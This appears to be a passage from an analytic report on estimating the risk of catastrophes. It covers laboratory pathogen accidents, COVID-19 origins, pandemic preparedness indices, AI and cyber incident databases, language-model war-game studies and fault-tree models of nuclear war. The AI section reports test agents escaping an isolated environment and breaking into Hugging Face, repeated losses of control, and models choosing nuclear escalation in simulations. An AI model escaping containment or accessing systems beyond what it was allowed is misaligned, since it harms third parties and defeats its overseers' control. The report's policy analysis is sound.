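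Manheim and Lewis found 71 events from 1975 to 2016. They included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that health workers caught from patients. They collected cases from news stories, books, government documents and journals, without a systematic search. Journals alone would have been a poor source, since an earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

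Of the 71 events, 28 (39%) date from 2003 to 2006, about a tenth of the period covered. American laboratories expanded their work on such pathogens after the anthrax letters, but a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, also requested accident records from American universities for those years. The list may count one accident twice, because it has two entries for foot-and-mouth disease at Plum Island, New York, in 1978, one with two infected steers and the other with "many cows." Manheim and Lewis describe the total as, at best, a lower bound.

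Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals and accident databases for laboratory infections with any pathogen. They found 309 infections and eight deaths. Half of the infections were with one common type of *Salmonella*, including 109 from a single outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309, probably more because of differences in reporting than because American laboratories are less safe.

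The review also lists 16 escapes. Most infected nobody, but at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, workers used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually comes from livestock. That leak infected 34 times as many people as all the laboratory infections in the review, so laboratory accidents seem to have a heavy tail, as wars do. SARS, a coronavirus that had caused an international epidemic in 2003, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within nine months. The Beijing escape spread into the community and killed the mother of an infected researcher.

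A larger collection of incidents shows a higher proportion of serious outcomes. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analyzed 1,126 incidents and found that 7% were fatal and 13% led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Those percentages probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary accident, because accidents that hurt people are more likely to be written up.

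The numbers are very different where the law requires reports. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must notify it of every release, including a needlestick or a spill that exposes a worker. The program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report* lists 273 releases that year, after which 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment and nobody fell ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that discover a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample, sent in 190 of the reports. The program's figures for 2023 show 215 releases and one sick worker.

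Canada also makes reporting compulsory. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 928 events there from 2016 to 2022. Few other countries have such a rule, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Without one, workers may stay silent to avoid blame, and laboratories to protect their funding.

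### The missing denominator

Even with a complete count of accidents, researchers could not calculate a rate without knowing how many laboratories do the work and for how many hours. In the United States in 2024, registered facilities reported 83 releases and had 8,902 people approved to handle the listed agents, or about 0.9 releases per 100 approved people. This rate is rough because an approved person might handle a pathogen every day or once a year.

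Even the number of laboratories worldwide is uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counted 38 at the highest of the four biosafety levels in 2010 and 2011. The United States alone had 1,362 at the third level in 2008, but there is no official world total.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. American release reports averaged 91 a year from 2004 to 2010, a third of the 2024 figure, even though more people had access to the agents in 2010 than in 2024. The increase may reflect more accidents or better reporting. Infections might be a more reliable measure, and there were 11 in those seven years. At that rate, we would expect about three in 2023 and 2024 combined, but there was only one. Even if the infection rate had not fallen, there would be an 18% chance of one or none.

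### From one infection to a pandemic

In January 2012, influenza researchers paused experiments meant to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They ended the pause a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate of the danger in an article calling for a moratorium on creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

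They began with American laboratories at the third biosafety level, which had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. Published models gave a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with a highly transmissible influenza would start a global outbreak. The rest is multiplication:

Infections per laboratory-year: 4 ÷ 2,044 = 0.2%

Lower estimate of pandemic risk: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

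Higher estimate: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year

Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a 1% to 11% chance of causing a pandemic. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue on similar grounds that even a moderate-sized research programme would put many lives at risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also had data from one US government institute, which recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time workers per year. For a laboratory with five full-time workers, that rate implies a 5% chance of an infection each year, 25 times the rate from the first source.

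The estimated rate is also based on only four infections. If they occurred independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets, objected that an average for many kinds of laboratory did not apply to one with special containment and vaccinated staff. Such a laboratory is probably safer than average, but its record is too short to show by how much. By the rule of three, showing that the infection rate was below 0.01% a year would require 30,000 laboratory-years without an infection.

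The SARS escapes provide a rough check on the other factor, the chance that an infection spreads. Four people caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, and none of them started a pandemic. If each infection had had a 60% chance of starting one, the probability of no pandemic would have been under 3%. If each had had a 5% chance, it would have been 81%. But people with SARS mostly infect others after they are clearly ill, so health officials can contain it more easily than influenza.

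On this estimate, the annual risk for the world depends on how many laboratories do this kind of research. With ten, the risk of a pandemic would be 0.1% to 1.2% a year, and with 50 it would be 0.5% to 5.8%. The risk of a catastrophe would be lower, because Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill as few as 2 million people or as many as 1.4 billion. These figures do not apply to the thousands of laboratories that handle less transmissible pathogens.

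Even an accurate probability would not be enough to decide whether the research should go ahead. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and colleagues want the benefits of the research compared with those that safer experiments could achieve.

### COVID-19 and the base rate

COVID-19 crossed the threshold for a catastrophe. The WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 2020 and 2021 alone. If the virus came from a laboratory, its escape would be the first known laboratory accident to kill 10 million people.

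Most virologists who study the origins of pandemics think Covid-19 came from animals. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and a 2024 study found traces of the virus there alongside genetic material from animals that could have carried it. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed to animals, but said it had not received much of the information needed to assess a leak.

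Supporters of the laboratory explanation point out that the data from China are incomplete and that nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading center for research on related coronaviruses, is in the same city as the market. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the pandemic's true origin. But US intelligence has found no direct evidence that the institute held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic, according to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026).

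American intelligence agencies remain divided over the origin of COVID-19. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart (2026), who favors the laboratory explanation, quotes a January 2025 memo in which the FBI supports that explanation with moderate confidence and the CIA with low confidence. The Department of Energy also supports it with low confidence, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favor an animal origin. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the US government declassified more documents in June 2026, but the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion.

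Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory matters for the base rate because there are so few other events to count. A record starting in 1975 covers 51 years. If COVID-19 had a natural origin, laboratories caused no catastrophes in that time, and the 95% upper bound is 5.7% a year. If it came from a laboratory, they caused one, and the 95% range is 0.05% to 10.4% a year. Readers can weight these two cases by how likely they think a laboratory origin is. The table shows weighted estimates calculated with the Jeffreys prior.

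| Chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Estimated annual risk of a catastrophe of laboratory origin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

Complete certainty either way would therefore change the estimate by only a factor of three. The 1.0% in the first row comes entirely from the prior. If pandemics of any severity are included, the 1977 influenza pandemic probably counts already, and a laboratory origin for COVID-19 would raise the count from one to two.

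Even if COVID-19 had a natural origin, it could still be a catastrophic failure of prevention for which governments are responsible, because they regulate wildlife markets, watch for outbreaks and decide how to respond. Its origin mainly determines whether it also counts as a catastrophe that a state may have caused.

### Can anyone measure preparedness in advance?

If researchers could measure how well governments prevent disasters, they could estimate the risk without waiting for disasters to happen. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on how ready they were for an epidemic, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, the COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to check those scores against how countries actually performed.

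*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak correlation of 0.31 between countries' index scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. Countries rated as better prepared had slightly more deaths, although they were expected to have fewer. But countries with high scores also tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed the result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier.

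*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made the adjustments one at a time, comparing countries with similar incomes 300 days after their first cases.

| Death rate used | Change for each 10% on the index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Also adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

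Only the last row suggests that preparation helped, and its range just reaches zero. The results also depend on timing. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation between scores and death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom went from +0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

The adjustments for age and missing deaths are sensible, and an index should not be judged less accurate because a country counts its dead properly. But researchers made them after seeing the outcome, when they could choose among many adjustments and dates. A fair test would be to fix the method now and apply it to the next pandemic. So far, the index seems to provide some information about how countries will do, but not enough to predict how any one government will perform.

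The United Kingdom was ranked second in the world for preparedness, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that it had been ill prepared. Its planners had concentrated on influenza, relied on an outdated strategy from 2011 and failed to act on lessons from earlier exercises. The inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, called the response "too little, too late." According to modelling cited in the report, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Unlike an index, the inquiry could examine documents and question ministers, but it also made its judgements already knowing the outcome.

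Successful prevention rarely gets this kind of scrutiny, because there are no deaths to explain. One exception began in 2004, when a supplier sent laboratories test kits containing H2N2, the influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic. People born after 1968 had no immunity to it. Manheim and Lewis count 2,750 recipient laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. In April 2005, health authorities ordered the samples destroyed, and there were no known infections. The order may have prevented a pandemic, or ordinary laboratory precautions may have been enough to prevent one.

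Suppose one government faces ten outbreaks that could become pandemics and stops nine of them, while another faces one and fails to stop it. Each has one pandemic on its record, despite their different success rates. To tell them apart, someone would have to record the outbreaks that governments stopped and estimate how far each would otherwise have spread.

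## Incident records and simulated crises for AI and cyber operations

AI systems and cyber weapons have a shorter history than nuclear weapons or pathogen laboratories, and few laws require anyone to report what goes wrong with them. Most of the public record comes from journalists, security companies and the developers themselves. It includes many frauds, thefts and malfunctions but no catastrophe. Researchers have therefore simulated crises in which language models or people decide whether to escalate, and some of these simulations end in nuclear war.

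### What goes into the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the archive's first 750 or so incidents. An entry begins when someone submits a published source, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's disclosure. An editor then decides whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened much the same way without the AI. A fatal car crash and a legal motion with invented citations can each count as one incident.

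Editors of the AI Incident Database record a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They include a case in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They also normally leave out errors that stay inside a company's tests. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they exclude most of the cases in which safeguards worked. Researchers could calculate how many of NORAD's false missile warnings went further because its files included the alarms that officers dismissed at once, but they can't make a similar calculation with the AI Incident Database.

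The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day to find incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The OECD gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards found, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, so the yearly total could be about 3,700 or about 11,000.

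The two projects also handle later news about an incident differently. Atherton and McGregor count a later lawsuit as a new report about the same incident. The OECD's software collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

Public trackers of state cyber operations, such as those of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also depend on discovery, since they normally list an operation only after a victim, a security company or a government has found it and blamed a state. They may never record successful spying, or malware that a state has planted in a power grid but not yet used.

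### Why the count can rise

A rise in the number of incidents in a database may reflect more danger, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. If reported incidents double while the use of AI grows fourfold, each use is half as likely as before to lead to a reported incident. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report any given incident, the true number of incidents has not changed, and the rate per use has fallen by three quarters.

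Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and news in English. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the yearly totals in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) may no longer match the database. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so an apparent trend across that date could be partly due to the change in method.

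A topic's share of media coverage can change even if incidents of that kind stay just as common. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The share for cyberattacks could fall just because deepfakes were getting more attention.

Most entries also have little to do with mass death. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents classified as malicious use. Only 2% of all incidents happened before the system's release, although a dangerous new model could cause harm while its developer is testing it.

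### Three state operations

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at companies including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack on record, but nobody has linked it to deaths on a large scale. A tracker that gives each operation one entry would count NotPetya the same as the theft of one official's emails.

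In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. China denied involvement. Anthropic could see the campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company would have had logs of the attack, so similar campaigns may be missing from the record.

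The best-documented military use of AI targeting is probably Israel's in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often approved a target in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even with full access to the military's files, an editor would struggle to apply the incident database's test, because it would require judging for each strike whether officers would have chosen the same target without the software. The incident database could therefore contain few clearly defined incidents, or none, even if AI had contributed to thousands of deaths.

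### When a company's accident is also a government's failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to California's complaint against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. No state ordered the attack, so it belongs in a record of state-level risk only if a government should have prevented it.

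Researchers had spent years urging officials to make sure that AI laboratories had adequate controls, but the warnings had led to little action, Fortune (2026) reported. The warnings were about this general kind of accident, and officials could not easily have foreseen this particular one, because one of the models was unreleased and no outside body routinely monitored what AI companies were running internally. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune that such models should be visible to outside overseers, and pointed to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside major banks.

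The law also did not require companies to report such an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company to request a briefing. The lack of a reporting rule could be called a government failure only if such a rule would have made a difference.

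A reporting rule might have helped. California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. If OpenAI noticed at the time and the law had required a report, a regulator would have had some weeks before the Hugging Face attack to demand better containment. If OpenAI found out only after the attack, a report would have come too late, and only advance inspection or a limit on testing could have helped.

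Responsibility is still in dispute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This has some support, since FedScoop reported that Anthropic's models had also broken out of test environments and gained access to systems three times. But if the problem is industry-wide, the case for holding governments partly responsible becomes stronger.

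Bonta also called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents." IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. Most of these cases might not have qualified for the AI Incident Database, which normally leaves out errors that stay inside tests. So the public databases are likely to miss the events that best show whether developers can control their systems.

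Even a complete list of incidents would not put a useful upper limit on the risk, and neither do counts of nuclear close calls. Eighty losses of control without a catastrophe are still consistent with a chance of catastrophe as high as about 3.8% per incident.

### No large events to compare with the small ones

Researchers can check whether a pattern found in small wars also holds for the two World Wars. They can't make the same check for AI or cyber operations, because neither has caused an event anywhere near 10 million deaths. Counting the years without a catastrophe can't replace that check, because it sets only a loose limit on the risk. If the record for cyber weapons starts in 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, then 16 years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 17% a year.

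As with nuclear close calls, nobody has measured the chance that a small incident grows into an enormous one. If there were 10,000 AI incidents a year, a one-in-a-million chance of each one escalating that far would mean an annual risk of 1%, and a one-in-a-billion chance would mean 0.001%. Ten years of records would probably look the same in both cases. Small incidents also may not be early stages of large ones. For example, researchers could learn almost nothing from a million deepfake scams about whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen.

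The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act on limited evidence may choose rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for more. Forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they can't derive their estimates from the incident record.

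### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can use simulations to study crises that have not occurred. An influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now obsolete. In each game, eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing every day from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games per model in each of three starting situations and found that all five models showed some form of escalation.

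Nuclear actions were rare, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. Training clearly affected the results, since GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, took nuclear actions far more often, at about 7% of its actions. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game when the game began without a conflict. At that rate, the real world would see about 31 a year, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

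Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one intention and act on another. To simulate accidents, Payne gave nuclear-level choices a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

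Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice through accidents and once because a model chose it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

The rules help explain this. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, a large enough lead in territory won the game, and civilian deaths did not count against the winner. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne also suggests that people may be less restrained than they have seemed so far, and that no crisis has yet tested them hard enough to show it.

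Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result by asking single questions. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8% to 22%.

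Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 decisions by the two players combined. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, scenarios and rules.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent gave nine models a single decision on the last turn of a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

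| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

No row gives the model's true rate of nuclear use. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the difference between the two conditions may not be due to the deadlines alone.

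Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the models' choices. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and its side was already winning, but never launched when the same prompt was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate for the English prompt to 93%. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Jensen and colleagues asked escalation questions five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers matched in just 43% of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States.

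These results are useful to a government considering a model as an adviser, since they show what can change the model's advice. But they go out of date quickly as new models appear. By July 2026, OpenAI was already testing agents built on GPT-5.6.

### How people compare

Language models that simulate leaders would be better evidence about real leaders if they behaved like people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by having 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers then had language models simulate teams in the same game and compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions.

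GPT-3.5 matched the experts statistically on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts better. Some of the differences pointed toward escalation and others away from it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets, but all three models were more likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon.

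The models failed more clearly at representing unusual people. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the simulated teams' choices. This is a serious weakness because the risk of catastrophe may depend on one exceptionally reckless or cautious leader. In 1962, for example, Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo when another officer wanted to fire it.

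The game had no nuclear option, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show this either. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research which found that nuclear use rose in early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models. But those programs worked very differently from language models, and the human players knew that nobody would die.

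Survey experiments test more people. In 2013, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, the results are good evidence that the difference in effectiveness changed their answers.

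In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino described to respondents a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would spare the United States an invasion with heavy American casualties. Close to 60% approved of the attack even when told it would kill 2 million Iranian civilians. This is evidence that public opinion might not restrain a president as much as the long absence of nuclear use suggests. It does not mean that a president would have a 60% chance of ordering the attack, because the respondents had no advisers, faced no retaliation and bore no responsibility for the result.

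An experiment can suggest how much a condition changes behavior, but not how likely the behavior is without that condition. Suppose future experiments with experienced officials found that a deadline made them three times as likely to choose nuclear use, and that the same ratio held for real leaders. A deadline could then raise the chance per crisis from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 10% to 30%, depending on the real chance without one. Estimating the annual risk would also require knowing how often such crises occur, which a simulation can't show because its designer decides how often they happen.

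## Models that build the probability from its parts

Risk analysts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. For nuclear war, they can count how often the early steps have happened, but they have to rely on judgment for the last ones, which have never happened.

### How the parts combine

The method comes from engineering. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The analyst works backward from the accident. If several failures must all happen, an AND gate joins them and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, an OR gate joins them and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. An event tree works forward from a first failure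 to everything that could follow. The National Academies describe the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study, as one of the first to use both kinds of tree on an engineered system.

As an invented example, suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a leader once in 50 years, and the leader would respond by launching one time in 20. The risk of war by this route is 2% × 5%, or 0.1% a year. If an unauthorized launch also had a 0.05% chance of starting a war each year, the total would be 0.15%.

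Each probability in a chain has to be conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 5% above must therefore be the chance that a leader launches after a convincing alarm, perhaps during a crisis, because the chance of a launch on an ordinary day would be far below 5%.

### A new crisis over Cuba

Martin Hellman's 2008 analysis considered only one route to nuclear war, another crisis over Cuba. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout from Hellman's course, explains the steps. Hellman counted three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis: the United States put missiles in Turkey, President Reagan threatened to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, and Washington planned missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis.

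| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 3 in 50 years, or 6% a year | Observed |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | Observed |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10% to 50% | Judged |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% | Judged |

Lowest result: 6% × 1/3 × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year

Highest result: 6% × 1/3 × 50% × 50% = 0.5% a year

The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two judged steps, but the two observed steps are uncertain too. Multiplying three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in 50 years. The number of events cancels out, so the answer would be the same if Hellman had found ten. One crisis in 50 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman later merged the two observed steps, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious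 bias.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start. It is a lower bound only if the probabilities set by judgment are not too high. Replacing the 10% chance of nuclear use with McGeorge Bundy's estimate of 1% would reduce the lowest result to 0.002%.

Judgments of this kind can also change quickly. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is an increase from 1.1% to 17% a year. At the higher rate, the chance of four years without a nuclear war would be 48%, so the absence of one since 2022 is weak evidence against that rate.

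### Models with more routes

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the chance of nuclear war by three routes. For crises, Lundgren started midway between Kennedy's and Bundy's odds for Cuba, then lowered the figure because no war had followed. The second route was a mishap that someone mistakes for an attack. The third was a conventional world war, which Lundgren assumed would turn nuclear 65% of the time. The three routes had a 13.4%, 44.1% and 19.2% chance of causing a nuclear war during the Cold War:

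1 − (1 − 0.134) × (1 − 0.441) × (1 − 0.192) = 60.9%

That is 2.1% a year over the Cold War's 44 years. Lundgren then halved or doubled ten of the assumptions. The total was 16.4% (about 0.4% a year) with all ten at their most optimistic and 94.7% (about 6.5% a year) with all ten at their most pessimistic.

Lundgren's estimate depends heavily on the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Lundgren counted it as the only time a command system had mistaken a mishap for an attack, even though Stanislav Petrov reported it as a false alarm. For the mishaps that actually occurred, the estimated chance of war was 34.9% with this incident included and 14.6% without it.

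Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree that covers only the danger that American or Russian leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch in response. They used American false-alarm records from 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's system worked in much the same way. They took 2% a year as the most likely rate of crises, following Hellman. They then calculated the risk 10,000 times by computer, each time picking a value for every uncertain input from its plausible range. The median result was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%.

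The fault tree treats crises separately because they weaken the checks on a false alarm. American warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two of these could justify a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one false signal from a satellite or radar would be enough. Even so, about half the risk in the model came from calm periods, because they last much longer. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm periods lowers the median to 0.3%.

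Barrett and colleagues point out that their estimate of 0.9% is close to Hellman's later estimate of 1%. The agreement is weak confirmation, since Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all causes and theirs covers only false alarms. Both estimates also use the same assumption about how often crises occur.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war. They describe 14 scenarios in two main groups, depending on whether a state knows it is striking first or wrongly believes it is retaliating. They also list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but give no probability, because that would take "considerable guesswork" about how close each incident came to war. Even the facts of some incidents are disputed. In some accounts, for example, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 never came close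 to firing its nuclear torpedo.

Luisa Rodriguez combined existing estimates in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). Her estimate of 0.38% a year is the simple average of Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9%, an expert survey's 0.24% and a forecasting group's 0.01%. The 0.9% makes up more than three-quarters of the total. Replacing it with the same model's mean of 2% would raise the average to 0.75%, while a geometric average of the original three would be 0.13%. Rodriguez warns against putting much weight on her estimate. It is also not an independent check on Barrett and colleagues' result, since it includes that result.

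| Model | Structure | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | One chain, from a Cuban crisis to full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Lundgren | Three routes to nuclear war | 2.1% (0.4% to 6.5%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Fault tree for war by false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Baum and colleagues | 14 scenarios | No estimate |
| Rethink Priorities | Average of three estimates | 0.38% |

### The decision to launch

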